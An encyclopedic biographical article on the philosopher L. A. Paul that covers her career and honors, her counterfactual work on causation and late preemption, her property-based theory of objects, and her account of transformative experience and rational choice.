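# L. A. Paul: a professional biography, from the metaphysics of causation to cognitive science and AI

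## Education, academic posts and honors

Laurie Ann Paul (born 1966), who publishes as L. A. Paul, is an American philosopher who holds a chair in philosophy and cognitive science at Yale University. Her oldest work is in metaphysics, the study of what exists and what it is like at the most general level, and includes writing on what it is for one event to cause another and what ordinary objects are. In the 2010s she became known well outside philosophy for her work on transformative experiences. These experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about or who they take themselves to be. Her most recent work is about what large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots, can know.

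Paul works as an analytic philosopher, defining concepts exactly and setting out arguments step by step. Much of her later work also belongs to cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, computer scientists, neuroscientists, linguists and philosophers.

### From chemistry to philosophy

Paul earned a bachelor's degree in biology and chemistry from Antioch College in Ohio in 1990 and has no undergraduate training in philosophy. The earliest publication on her curriculum vitae is a 1994 chemistry paper, written with three co-authors, on compounds that make amines fluoresce so that chemists can detect them.

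Paul gave the fullest account of how she changed direction in *L.A. Paul*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss. She was recalling events from some thirty-five years earlier, and she says she is hazy about some of the timing. Her parents wanted her to become a doctor, and she took the medical school entrance exam. She loved solving problems in organic chemistry but was hopeless in the laboratory. One course, in gravimetric analysis (measuring how much of a substance a sample contains by weighing it), was a single semester-long project in which students heated a compound in small clay pots. Oil from a fingertip could spoil the measurement. A few weeks before the end, Paul brushed against a pot and lost the whole semester's work. She concluded that she could not be a chemist, though she now thinks a more worldly student would have realized that other people can do the bench work.

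Philosophy had gone no better for Paul, who signed up for two courses and dropped both within weeks. The first, an introductory lecture for about 300 students at a large state school, opened with Descartes on mind and body. She could not see how this related to the questions she cared about, and she dropped the course after a teaching assistant hated her first paper. The second, in philosophy of law, went wrong in much the same way, and she thinks she was partly to blame.

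In 2013, Paul told Richard Marshall of the online magazine *3:AM* that she had decided to become a philosopher early in college, before taking any philosophy classes or reading much philosophy, and that she didn't really know why. When Ferriss pressed harder, she named some partial causes, among them the novels of Hermann Hesse and Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn and the actors and artists she worked alongside in a Chicago bar. She still maintained that she had no real explanation.

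The wish became a plan through a job driving Antioch's invited speakers to and from the airport. One passenger was Quentin Smith, a philosopher who worked on time and stood somewhat outside the mainstream. On a drive of about an hour and a half, Paul told him she thought a lot about time and about what it is like to have a point of view. Smith told her these were philosophical questions and that she should start with Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time*, a famously difficult book about the self and its relation to time. She went straight to the library. By the time she drove him back to the airport, she had managed ten pages, and he offered to teach her.

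### A master's degree by mail

To apply to doctoral programs, Paul needed some qualification in philosophy and a paper to show. Antioch offered an individualized master's degree by correspondence, which was close to what she needed. Students paid the university, arranged their own studies and found a professor to approve them. Smith agreed to approve Paul's, and she took out student loans.

To find teachers, she wrote to philosophers she had never met and offered each $250 to correspond with her about their work and comment on one of her papers. Smith suggested a friend who worked on the philosophy of time. Paul also wanted to study with women, of whom the field had few, so she picked out two recent books by women at a bookstore, one in the philosophy of mind and one in the philosophy of science. Everyone she wrote to said yes, but the plan fell through with one of them, a logician, because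 Paul had never taken even elementary logic. In a 2011 interview with the blog New APPS, she named the three who taught her as Nancy Cartwright, Lynne Rudder Baker and Nathan Oaklander. A reader quoted the interview beneath a post by Kieran Healy (2011), *Interview with the Philosopher*.

Paul worked through the three books chapter by chapter. According to a *New Yorker* profile that Ferriss read aloud, she sent each correspondent at least 20 typewritten pages every two weeks, mostly objections and questions. By Paul's account, the replies ran to ten pages or more. Only one of the three accepted her payment, and Paul declined to tell Ferriss which one. Antioch awarded the degree in 1993.

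Some of these connections lasted. Oaklander later reprinted Paul's first philosophy article, on the truth conditions of tensed sentences, in an anthology on time. Paul published an essay on Cartwright's account of laws of nature in 2002. A decade later, she told Marshall that Cartwright's work was "brilliant, challenging and insightful" but that Cartwright was wrong to be skeptical about universal laws. The short reading list she gave Marshall included Smith's book *The Felt Meanings of the World*, which she recommended again to Ferriss in 2025.

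### Princeton

Princeton admitted her ("amazingly", in her word) to its doctoral program, where she earned a second master's degree in 1996 and a PhD in 1999. David Lewis, one of the leading metaphysicians of the twentieth century, supervised her dissertation, *Essays on Causation*. Lewis had worked out the standard rules for interpreting counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been otherwise. Much of his philosophy, including an influential theory of causation, relied on them.

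Paul told Ferriss that she took up causation partly because she and Lewis understood each other's way of thinking, a connection she had with hardly anyone else at Princeton. Another reason was that she could learn the tools for working on causation, but could find no literature in her own tradition on the questions about selves and experience that had brought her into philosophy. She describes her later book *Transformative Experience* as a return to her roots.

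Paul published four philosophy articles before receiving her doctorate: two on causation, one on tense, and one on poetry and sympathy in John Stuart Mill's ethics.

### Academic posts

Paul's October 2025 curriculum vitae lists the following appointments. Several overlap because she held research fellowships abroad alongside her American posts.

| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | Yale University | Assistant professor of philosophy |
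| 2001–2008 | University of Arizona | Assistant professor of philosophy; associate professor from 2007 |
| 2001–2005 | Australian National University | Research fellow in philosophy |
| 2008–2018 | University of North Carolina, Chapel Hill | Associate professor of philosophy; professor from 2012; Eugene Falk Distinguished Professor from 2016 |
| 2014–2018 | University of St Andrews, Scotland | Professorial fellow, Arché Philosophical Research Centre |
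| 2018– | Yale University | Professor of philosophy and cognitive science; Millstone Family Professor of Philosophy from 2021 |
| 2020– | Yale University | Professor of psychology (secondary appointment) |
| 2021– | Wu Tsai Institute, Yale University | Leader of the Self and Society Initiative |

Paul returned to Yale in 2018, seventeen years after she had left. Her first appointment there had been in philosophy alone, but the new one was in both the Philosophy Department and the Cognitive Science Program. Leiter Reports, a blog that tracks hiring in academic philosophy, announced the appointment that June in *Paul from North Carolina to Yale*. The notice listed her fields as metaphysics, the philosophy of cognitive science and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief and evidence), and called the move a big loss for Chapel Hill. The psychology appointment followed two years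 later. By then Paul was regularly publishing with psychologists and researchers who build computer models of the mind, often in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society.

The Wu Tsai Institute is Yale's center for research on human cognition. By April 2026 Paul was describing her role there under another name. She says in *Philosophical and Computational Foundations of Cognition* that she chairs a group of that title, which brings together researchers from across the university to develop philosophical and computational theories of cognition. She has also served on a Yale task force on how artificial intelligence affects the university's research, scholarship and operations. Her home page still listed the Millstone chair as her post in November 2026.

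### Fellowships, prizes and grants

Paul held a college professorship at Arizona in 2005. She turned down another in 2008, the year she left for Chapel Hill. She held a fellowship at the National Humanities Center, a residential research institute in North Carolina, in 2011–12, and a Guggenheim Fellowship in 2014–15. Both fellowships give scholars time for their own research.

Paul has won two major prizes for different parts of her work. In 2014 the American Philosophical Association, the main professional body for philosophers in the United States, gave its Sanders Book Prize to *Causation: A User's Guide*, which she wrote with the Harvard philosopher Ned Hall. *Transformative Experience*, which made her widely known for work on a different subject, came out the same year.

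Paul's newer work earned her the 2020 Lebowitz Prize, which she shared with Agnes Callard of the University of Chicago, author of *Aspiration*. The American Philosophical Association awards the prize jointly with Phi Beta Kappa, the American academic honor society. A bequest from Eve Lewellis Lebowitz established it in 2012, according to the association's *2020 Lebowitz Prize Awarded to Philosophers Callard and Paul* (2020). It always goes to two philosophers who hold contrasting views on a topic of current interest and who then debate it at a public symposium, according to The Key Reporter's *2020 Lebowitz Prize*. Paul and Callard's topic was "Personal Transformation and Practical Reason". Gabriel Richardson Lear, a Chicago colleague of Callard's who nominated them both, told UChicago News that neither was afraid to make or to receive "a pointed objection".

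Callard holds that people can aspire to become someone different and work their way into it. Paul objects that if the person I would become is alien to me now, I have no coherent way of aspiring to be that person, though she admitted to Ferriss that this summary was radically simplified. By Paul's account, Callard accepts some incoherence because Callard thinks the standard model of rationality is broken.

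In 2022 the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which brings foreign researchers to Germany, gave Paul a €65,000 research award for academic achievement. Philosophers at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich sponsored the award.

Paul's largest grants have come from the John Templeton Foundation, a private funder with a long-standing interest in religion and the meaning of life. From 2014 to 2017, she directed "The Experience Project" with Michael Rea and Samuel Newlands of the University of Notre Dame. The foundation gave the project $4.8 million, and it covered religious as well as transformative experience. A second Templeton grant, of $1.15 million for 2024 to 2027, supports "The Revelation Project", on how people find meaning in transformative experiences outside religion. In 2016 and 2017, Paul and the Australian economist John Quiggin also held a grant of 475,000 Australian dollars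 from the Australian Research Council to look for choice procedures that people could follow given what they are able to know.

She is also writing a book, provisionally titled *Replacing Yourself*, for Farrar, Straus and Giroux. Her *CV & Bio* lists its subjects as self-construction, transformative experience, humility and the fear of mental corruption. In the 2025 interview, she said the book was for readers outside philosophy and about two years away.

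### Lectures, workshops and service

Paul began as a metaphysician, but she has also been invited to lecture to audiences outside philosophy. In December 2016 she addressed the Pontifical Academy of Sciences at the Vatican on artificial intelligence and the self. In 2019 she gave the annual lecture at Melbourne University named after Barry Taylor and David Lewis, her former supervisor. A medical school in New York invited her to give a named lecture in 2022, and in October 2024 she gave a Presidential Special Lecture at the Society for Neuroscience's meeting in Chicago.

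Paul has been organizing annual philosophy meetings for more than twenty years. She ran the Arizona Ontology Conference (ontology is the branch of metaphysics concerned with what there is) from 2004 to 2008 and, after changing employers, the Carolina Metaphysics Workshop from 2009 to 2013. The Ranch M&E Workshop, on metaphysics and epistemology (the theory of knowledge), began in 2013 and continued after she moved to Yale.

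Paul lists eighteen events, including workshops and conferences, that other people organized around her research between September 2014 and October 2025. Most were academic meetings on transformative experience, held in cities including Seattle, Istanbul and Helsinki. One was a contemporary art fair in Turin.

Paul chaired the program committee for the American Philosophical Association's Eastern Division in 2012 and sat on the executive committee of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology from 2017 to 2021. Since 2022 she has been a philosophy delegate for Oxford University Press in the United States, advising the press on what to publish.

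## Causation and the metaphysics of objects

In her early papers on causation, Paul tries to repair a theory developed by her supervisor, Lewis. In 1973 Lewis took up an idea that David Hume had mentioned only in passing, that a cause is something without which its effect would not have happened. Philosophers call this a counterfactual analysis of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes Lewis's version as the best known and most thoroughly elaborated.

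The main rivals to Lewis's analysis at the time were regularity theories, on which, roughly, one event causes another if events of the first kind are always followed by events of the second. These theories have trouble with cases like a barometer reading, which reliably falls before a storm but doesn't cause it. Lewis's analysis gives the right answer, because the storm would have come even if the reading hadn't fallen. To work out what would have happened, Lewis keeps history as it was until just before the supposed cause, removes that event by a small violation of the laws of nature, and then lets everything follow the laws again. So he doesn't reason backward from a steady barometer to high pressure and clear skies.

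### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits at 10.0 seconds and shatters it. Billy's rock arrives at 10.2 seconds, when the bottle is already broken. Suzy's throw plainly caused the shattering and Billy's didn't. But without Suzy's throw the bottle would still have shattered, a fifth of a second later, so if causation is just dependence, her throw is not a cause.

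Preemption occurs when one event causes an effect that a backup would otherwise have caused. Lewis's 1973 theory accounted for some cases by defining causation as a chain of dependence, so that a cause need only be linked to its effect through intermediate events, each of which depends on the one before.

Chains of dependence identify the cause when something stops the backup process early. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther describe a version in which Suzy's rock deflects Billy's in mid-flight. Suppose the rocks collide at 6 seconds. If Suzy's rock had vanished at 8 seconds, the bottle would have survived, because Billy's rock was already off course. The shattering therefore depends on the flight of Suzy's rock at 8 seconds, and that flight depends on her throw, so her throw is a cause through a chain of two links.

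In the original story, nothing deflects Billy's rock. If Suzy's rock had vanished at 8 seconds, or even at 9.9, Billy's would have broken the bottle at 10.2. Only the shattering stops Billy's rock from breaking the bottle, so no earlier event can serve as the missing link. Philosophers call this late preemption.

One way out is to insist that a shattering at 10.2 would have been a different event, which would make the actual shattering depend on Suzy's throw. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, objected that we don't normally treat events as so fragile. He had recently postponed a seminar talk from October to December instead of canceling it, because he wanted that very event to take place. Fragile events also have far too many causes. Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, imagine someone who gets a sore throat from a long walk and talk with a friend. Because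 the person stopped to pick up a bag first, the sore throat comes at 4:00 instead of 3:59. If a sore throat at 3:59 would have been a different event, then picking up the bag caused the one at 4:00.

### Keeping track of the time

Paul published two papers on the problem in 1998, "Problems with Late Preemption" and "Keeping Track of the Time". Her solution keeps our ordinary idea of events and adds the time of the effect to the definition of dependence. In the wording that Lewis quotes, an effect depends on a distinct event if, without that event, the effect would never have occurred or "would have occurred later than the time that it actually did occur". She still defines causation as a chain of such dependence.

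Suzy's throw is a cause because without it the bottle would have shattered at 10.2 instead of 10.0, while Billy's is not, since the bottle would still have shattered at 10.0 without it. It no longer matters whether a shattering at 10.2 would have been the same event.

The definition treats causes that hasten an effect differently from causes that delay it. Suppose a headwind slowed Suzy's rock, which would otherwise have hit at 9.9. Without the wind, the shattering would have come earlier, not later, so the wind is not a cause under the definition, though a tailwind would have been. Lewis saw no good reason for this asymmetry. He proposed replacing "later than" with "at a time different from" and reported that Paul favored the change too.

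The change has an awkward consequence, which Lewis had pointed out in the 1980s. If a doctor keeps a patient alive until 4:12 who would otherwise have died at 4:08, the doctor's action would count as a cause of the death. Collins and colleagues reply that the example makes it easy to confuse causing the death with killing the patient. The doctor clearly didn't kill the patient, but the doctor's action may still be among the causes of a death at 4:12.

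Psychologists have since studied how people judge such cases. *Temporal and Existential Causation* (2026) reports six experiments in which participants could distinguish causes that hasten or delay an event from causes that generate or prevent one. This partly supports the amended definition, because people treat a change of timing as a causal influence. But they also treat it as a different kind of influence from making something happen, and the definition does not distinguish the two.

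A second difficulty is that almost anything can shift the time of an event a little. A full stomach slows a poison, so under the amended definition the victim's dinner is a cause of death. Billy's rock exerts a minute gravitational pull on Suzy's, and if that changes the moment of impact, his throw becomes a cause again. Lewis answered that we can neglect such differences when they are small compared with the difference the real cause makes. That works for a gap of a fifth of a second, but it makes the contrast between Suzy's throw and Billy's a matter of degree.

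In the hardest cases, removing the cause makes no difference to when the effect occurs. Collins and colleagues describe one with signals between neurons, but it also works with rocks. Suppose Suzy's rock exerts a force that slows Billy's, and that without this force his would have hit at exactly 10.0. Without her throw, the bottle would have shattered at the same moment and in the same way. Her rock still broke the bottle, but neither version of the definition counts her throw as a cause. Paul and her two co-authors suggest that looking for a solution in the timing "may be misguided", so by 2004 she had jointly expressed serious doubt about her own repair.

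The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer found another such case, which he called trumping. A sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same instant, and the soldiers, who obey the higher rank when orders conflict, advance. Schaffer argues that only the major's order caused this, even though the soldiers would have advanced at the same time on the sergeant's order alone.

Lewis replaced his original analysis with a broader one, which he called influence. Under this analysis, causation depends on whether changes in when and how the cause happens, as well as whether it happens, would change when and how the effect happens. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock or aimed a little lower, the bottle would have shattered differently, whereas similar changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. Lewis wrote that under the customs of the natural sciences his paper would have been a joint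 one with four of his students, including Paul, though the five had not agreed on a common position. Philosophers are still producing counterexamples to the influence analysis. Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, compares one from Schaffer with one from Ned Hall and finds Hall's stronger.

### Causes as property instances

Paul next argued, in *Aspect Causation* (2000), that causes and effects are property instances, which she calls aspects. An aspect is a particular thing's having a particular property. In most theories, causes and effects are events.

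Her example concerns transitivity, the principle that if one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, then the first causes the third. Suzy breaks her right wrist, so she writes her philosophy paper with her left hand. She sends the paper to a journal, which accepts it. The break caused her to write the paper left-handed, and her writing the paper caused the journal to accept it. By transitivity, the broken wrist caused the journal to accept the paper, which is absurd.

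If causes and effects are aspects of events, the two steps do not form a causal chain. The break caused Suzy's writing to be left-handed, but other features of the writing led the journal to accept the paper. Since the two steps do not share a middle term, transitivity does not apply, and Paul can keep the principle.

A defender of events could say instead that there were two events, a writing and an essentially left-handed writing, in the same place at the same time. Collins and colleagues explain the problem with multiplying events this way. When Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, there would be many throws, some of which could have happened a little differently and some of which could not, and just as many breakings. "Suzy's throw caused the breaking" would be true of some pairs and false of others, though the sentence is plainly true. A theory of causation that uses aspects also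 doesn't need to settle first where one event ends and another begins, a question on which philosophers disagree.

Aspects don't remove every threat to transitivity. In one case the three authors discuss, a train is heading for a woman tied to the track. Jill flips a switch that sends the train along the left branch instead of the right, but the branches rejoin before they reach the woman. Each step from the flip to the death looks like ordinary causation, yet few people would say that flipping the switch caused the death. Hall argued that aspects are not enough for the hardest cases for transitivity.

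### The two books

"Aspect Causation" and the longer version of Lewis's paper appeared in *Causation and Counterfactuals* (2004), which Paul edited with John Collins and Hall and dedicated to Lewis's memory. The book contains eighteen papers, twelve of them new, and so many puzzle cases that the editors added an index of more than 200. In a review, Murphy (2005) thought the book embodied the best of analytic philosophy. He also found it less unified than its title suggests, since several papers are not mainly about counterfactuals, and suspected that non-experts would often struggle to follow it.

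By then Paul and Hall had written a survey of preemption, which Strevens (2007) recommended in *Mackie Remixed* as "excellent and wide-ranging". In their later, prizewinning book, *Causation: A User's Guide*, Paul and Hall (2013) test the main theories of causation against a set of examples. Besides counterfactual theories, they cover theories based on regularities, causal models, contrasts (on which an event is a cause only relative to some alternative), "de facto" dependence and the transfer of conserved quantities such as energy.

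The bottle example shows how such a test works. On a simple regularity theory, Billy's throw is as much a cause as Suzy's, because given the laws of nature, either would have been enough to break the bottle. A transfer theory does better, because only Suzy's rock passed energy to the bottle. But it helps little in other cases. Collins and colleagues doubt, for example, that tracing the energy explains much about why Billy blushes when Suzy kisses him. On Stephen Yablo's de facto theory, Suzy's throw is a cause because, holding fixed that Billy's rock never touched the bottle, the bottle would have survived without her throw. The difficulty is finding a principled rule for what to hold fixed.

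In 2004, Paul, Hall and Collins considered how much weight a counterexample should carry, and listed eight ways to defend a theory against an awkward intuition. The answer depends largely on the theory's purpose. If it describes the concept of causation that people already have, it must fit their judgments and also explain why some are firmer than others. The judgment about the bottle case is firm, and no redescription makes Billy's throw seem like the cause. People's judgments are less firm in a case where Suzy catches a ball on its way to a window. If Sally is standing behind her, ready to catch the ball if she misses, many people say that Suzy saved the window. They are less sure if a brick wall takes Sally's place, because the window no longer seems to have been in danger. A philosopher who wants to replace the ordinary concept with a cleaner one has more freedom to overrule such wavering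 judgments, but still cannot ignore them all.

Paul and Hall pay particular attention to three groups of problem cases: redundant causation, omissions and failures of transitivity. Redundant causation includes preemption and ties. If both rocks had hit at exactly 10.0, the shattering would have depended on neither throw. It might be acceptable for a theory to deny that either throw alone was a cause, but not to imply that the shattering had no cause.

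If omissions can be causes, there seem to be too many causes. Billy fails to turn up for lunch, and Suzy is sad. She wouldn't have been sad if he had come, so his absence looks like a cause. But she also wouldn't have been sad if Bill Gates had arrived with a check for $10 million. If dependence is enough for causation, Gates's absence is a cause of her sadness too, along with countless others. Helen Beebee concludes that omissions explain things without causing them. Lewis accepted all the extra causes and held that most are not worth mentioning. The 2004 introduction cautions against that defense unless it comes with details, because a similar excuse could rescue the silly theory that every event causes every later one.

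Omissions can also create problems for the claim that causation is transitive. Suppose someone leaves a bomb outside a door, and a friend of the intended victim finds it and defuses it. If the bomb caused the defusing and the defusing caused the victim's survival, transitivity implies that the bomb caused the victim's survival, which seems wrong. Hall answers that the survival only depends on the defusing, which prevented something that would have prevented the survival. If that sort of dependence isn't enough for causation, the example doesn't refute transitivity.

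In their own summary of the book, Paul and Hall write that neither common sense nor long philosophical debate has produced "anything like agreement on the correct analysis", and they endorse none of the competing theories. The book offers rules for conducting the debate and assesses the existing proposals. Raffaella Campaner, Max Kistler, Tim Maudlin and Georgie Statham reviewed it for academic journals. Maudlin already held a rival view, having argued in the 2004 collection that our thinking about causes starts from laws about how things behave when left alone and laws about what makes them deviate, rather than from counterfactuals.

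### Objects made of properties

Paul's theory of objects gives properties an even larger role. In *A One Category Ontology* (2016), Paul argues that everything, from cups to people to stars, is built out of properties. A cup is a fusion of its properties, in the sense in which a wall is a fusion of its bricks, so its redness, shape and mass are literally parts of it. These properties are repeatable, so the same redness can be part of many things. Paul therefore rejects the view of most metaphysicians that the cup is one sort of entity, its redness is another, and a special relation called instantiation ties them together.

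Her main argument is that her view is more economical. Philosophers already need the relation of part to whole, and if it can also do what instantiation does, they can drop both instantiation and the second category. She takes her basic rules from the standard theory of parts: nothing is a proper part of itself, no two things are proper parts of each other, and a part of a part is a part of the whole.

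Other philosophers had described objects as bundles of properties, but Paul thinks they reintroduced the old division into two categories. In a lecture handout, she lists under "Two-category mistakes" the philosopher D. C. Williams's contrast between the "thin" color of a lollipop and its "chunky" stick. She also argues that physics supports her view, since standard interpretations of quantum field theory rule out a world built from tiny localized particles. Her theory of objects also fits her view of causation, because she takes causes and effects to be properties with locations.

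In "Logical Parts" (2002) and "Coincidence as Overlap" (2006), Paul applied the theory to the old puzzle of how two solid objects can fill exactly the same space. When a sculptor shapes a lump of clay into a statue, the statue and the lump are in the same place and weigh the same, so they seem to be one thing. But squashing would destroy the statue and not the lump, so they seem to be two. On her account, they are two fusions that share most of their parts, much as two roads can share a stretch of pavement. They share a single mass, which is why they don't weigh twice as much together. They differ because each also has properties that the other lacks, such as the lump's capacity to survive squashing.

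Kriegel (2021) finds that Paul's theory elegantly answers several standard challenges to bundle theories. *L.A. Paul's logical parts* objects to the idea that having a property is the same as having it as a part. It points out that the property of being human is part of the larger property of being human and female, but that larger property is not a human being. Paul could require that only fusions containing a location have properties in the ordinary sense, but the paper replies that this seems to conflict with her view that persons, who last through time, don't contain a location.

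Another objection uses Max Black's example of a universe that contains only two exactly similar spheres. If a sphere is just its properties, and these are repeatable, the two spheres should be one. Shiver (2014), in *Mereological bundle theory and the identity of indiscernibles*, argues that a theory with the explanatory power of Paul's can't avoid the principle behind this objection, that things with all the same properties are identical. But he also thinks a fully developed version of the theory can redescribe Black's universe so that it is no longer a counterexample. Keinänen and Tahko (2019), in *Bundle Theory with Kinds*, compare Paul's theory with a rival that adds kinds, and apply both to particles in quantum physics, including bosons that share a location.

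Peter van Inwagen, whose work on ontological categories was Paul's starting point, disagrees with her about what objects are. He takes them to be substances that have properties by standing in a relation to them, not by containing them. In 2011 he argued that attempts to build objects out of properties fail. Paul's "A One Category Ontology" later appeared in a volume on themes from his work, with his reply.

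## Transformative experience and the move into cognitive science

Metaphysicians often start from how the world seems, and in 2010 Paul published two papers on how far they can trust those appearances. In "A New Role for Experimental Work in Metaphysics", she argued that philosophers who rely on judgments about ordinary experience should consider what cognitive scientists have learned about those judgments. She took this approach herself in "Temporal Experience", using research on perception to explain why time seems to pass.

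### Why time seems to pass

Some philosophers hold that time really passes. On their view, events start in the future, become present and recede into the past, and present events have a special property of nowness. Reductionists, including Paul, hold that events only stand in unchanging relations of earlier, later and simultaneous. They think a leaf wilts if it is crisp at one time and limp at a later time, and that time itself does not pass. Their opponents reply that people plainly feel time passing and that only real passage could explain the feeling, so Paul looked for another explanation.

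Paul explains the feeling of nowness as part of being conscious. Seeing red is always seeing red now, so events need no extra property to explain the feeling. The philosopher Arthur Prior had asked why someone whose head hurt at noon would say "thank goodness that's over" at three o'clock if both times are equally real. Paul answers that the person is glad to have no pain at three o'clock.

Paul used experiments on apparent motion to explain the feeling of flow. A computer flashes a dot on the left of a screen, then one on the right, in rapid alternation. Viewers see a single dot moving back and forth, even if they know how the trick works. If the left dot is red and the right one green, the moving dot seems to change color about halfway across. The brain receives only still images and produces an experience of flowing change. She suggests the brain does the same with successive states of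 the world outside the laboratory.

Someone might object that the viewers are detecting the real passage of time. Paul replies that the flow disappears when the flashes are far enough apart, even though time, if it passes at all, would still be passing.

Paul needed only to show that the feeling of time passing has a reasonable explanation other than passage itself. The dots don't prove that time doesn't pass, because they flash one after another, and the two sides disagree about whether one event can follow another without passage. She offered her account as an empirical possibility that further work in psychology might confirm or disconfirm.

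Paul noticed that the argument for the passage of time resembles a familiar argument about the mind. In both, philosophers infer from what an experience is like that the world contains something extra. She rejected both inferences. In her next project, she asked what people can know about an experience they have never had.

### Vampires and Vegemite

The idea came to Paul after she had her first child. She had been unsure about having children and had tried to decide by working out what it would be like. She told Ferriss that the pregnancy guide *What to Expect When You're Expecting* "answered no questions for me whatsoever". Once she was sleeping enough to think clearly, she realized she had been through something philosophers in her tradition never discussed. Writing about it scared her, because she had built a reputation on causation and time and now "was going to talk about babies".

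Philosophy blogs were discussing a draft of Paul's paper *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* by 2013, but it did not appear in print until 2015, after her book *Transformative Experience* (2014).

The book opens with the example of becoming a vampire. In the version Paul told Ferriss, Dracula approaches a tourist in a Romanian castle and offers to make the tourist a vampire. The change is painless but irreversible, and the offer comes only once. The tourist has until midnight to decide. Friends who have already become vampires say it's fabulous, but that no human could understand what it is like. The tourist would come to thirst for blood, an idea that now seems alien. Paul lets the vampires drink artificial blood, or the blood of humanely raised animals, to keep ethics out of the example.

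Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and the person couldn't have learned this without it. Her model is the philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary, who knows all the science of color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees red, she learns what seeing red is like. Lewis made the same point with Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread whose taste he didn't know because he had never tried it.

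An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences or sense of self. Tasting Vegemite for the first time rarely does this. Paul thinks having a first child usually gives people feelings they have never had before and also changes what they care about. She reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are both new in this way and personally transformative. Her other examples include going to war, emigrating and getting a cochlear implant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* adds changes in social position, such as Pip's in *Great Expectations*, an example from Elizabeth Barnes.

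### Why the calculation fails

Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should choose the option with the highest expected value. To calculate an option's expected value, they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Paul allows for rough estimates, since nobody does this exactly.

Suppose a woman without children is deciding whether to have a child, and cares only about what her life will be like. The numbers in this table are invented and range from 0 to 100.

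| Option | Value she can assign now | Actual value by her present preferences | Actual value by the preferences she would have as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remain childless | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Have a child | Unknown | 40 | 80 |

She knows only the first column of values. Even if she were certain to conceive, she couldn't complete the calculation, because an unknown value multiplied by a probability of one is still unknown. So she has no basis for choosing either to have a child or to remain childless, since she can't tell whether the missing number is above or below 60. Paul says that even if she guessed 80 and turned out to be right, the guess would not be rational, because she had no evidence for it.

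One rule for decisions with unknown probabilities, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This works for a diner in the Midwest who orders steak instead of an unfamiliar seafood dish, because the diner has eaten good and bad seafood before. But Paul points out that using maximin still requires knowing the values of the outcomes, so it doesn't work for a visitor to Australia who has never tasted anything like Vegemite.

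Suppose an oracle fills in the missing numbers. The woman still has a problem, because becoming a parent would change her preferences. Her present preferences favor remaining childless, 60 to 40, but the preferences she would have as a parent favor having the child, 80 to 30. She can't settle which preferences to use just by following the instruction to maximize value.

In the 2025 interview, Paul described this second problem as a failure of act-state independence. In decision theory, independence usually means that a person's act doesn't influence which state the world is in. Paul applies the idea to the state of the person choosing. People who try a new ice cream keep the same tastes, so their verdict afterward is meaningful by the standards they had before. If the ice cream changed their whole profile of tastes, the act of trying it would have changed the chooser's state. Paul calls independence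 an axiom of rational choice theory. Some versions of the theory let acts influence states, but applying them still requires knowing whose values to count.

The argument applies only to people who choose based on what an outcome will be like for them. It doesn't apply to a farmer who wants more hands to work the land, or to a tourist who refuses Dracula's offer because vampires are immoral. Paul accepts that despair isn't a rational response for people who can't have a child and wanted one because they expected parenthood to be the best life for them. She calls this consequence disturbing, but adds that their response is neither wrong nor blameworthy.

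### Asking other people

Paul argues that people can't learn what having a child would be like by asking parents, because descriptions can't convey this kind of experience. Hearing that Vegemite tastes a bit like Marmite doesn't help someone who has never tasted Marmite. Looking after a niece teaches people how to change a diaper, but not what it is like to carry, give birth to and raise a child of their own. In the vampire example, becoming a vampire may also make people glad to be vampires, so their enthusiasm may be weak evidence for someone deciding whether to become one.

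Instead of imagining what having a child would be like, a person could use statistics to find out whether parents or childless people are generally better off, and join the better-off group. The studies Paul cited, from 1989 to 2013, gave mixed results. Many found that parents with children at home were less satisfied with life on average, while one found that fathers were more satisfied and mothers were not. A particular person could not use any of these studies to determine whether they would be among the more satisfied or less satisfied parents.

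Paul also objects to deciding by statistics alone. She imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides not to have one because the averages favor remaining childless. Paul finds this bizarre, because Sally's own feelings about having a child play no part in her decision. In the book she says that Sally would be "giving up autonomy for the sake of rationality".

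Bykvist (2015), in a review of the book also titled *Transformative Experience*, doesn't see why. If Sally wants a child because she expects to be happier, and then learns that she probably wouldn't be, she serves her own goal by changing her mind. Bykvist is right about this case, but Paul's objection works better if Sally wants a child for its own sake and gives up that wish because of the averages. The lack of evidence about individuals is a more serious difficulty, but better research could reduce it. Paul suspects that research won't remove it entirely, because people would still need to know things about themselves that they can't learn before the experience.

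### Calculating with an unknown value

In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew argues that people can calculate expected utility without knowing their own values. They can treat a value as an uncertain fact about the world, like tomorrow's weather, and assign probabilities to the possibilities. They don't need to know what the experience is like, because the possible values are just numbers.

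In his example, 70% of people like you in a survey place a high value on being a parent and 30% place a low value on it. If a high value is 80 and a low value is 20, having a child has an expected value of 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62, slightly more than the 60 for remaining childless in the table above.

Paul had considered a simpler version of this move, in which a person lists "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" as possible outcomes. She replied that the labels don't supply values, because nobody can know how intense the delight or disgust would be without having tasted Vegemite. Pettigrew can answer that this is more uncertainty of the same kind and that other people's reports are evidence about the intensity.

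Her other reply concerns authenticity. She wants people to choose "in a way that is true to ourselves", by examining their own preferences, and thinks that people who rely on others' reports are alienated from the choice. Pettigrew answers that he would consult the survey to learn about himself. He would stop relying on it if he found out that the people surveyed differed drastically from him in every other respect, whereas someone who was merely following the majority would not.

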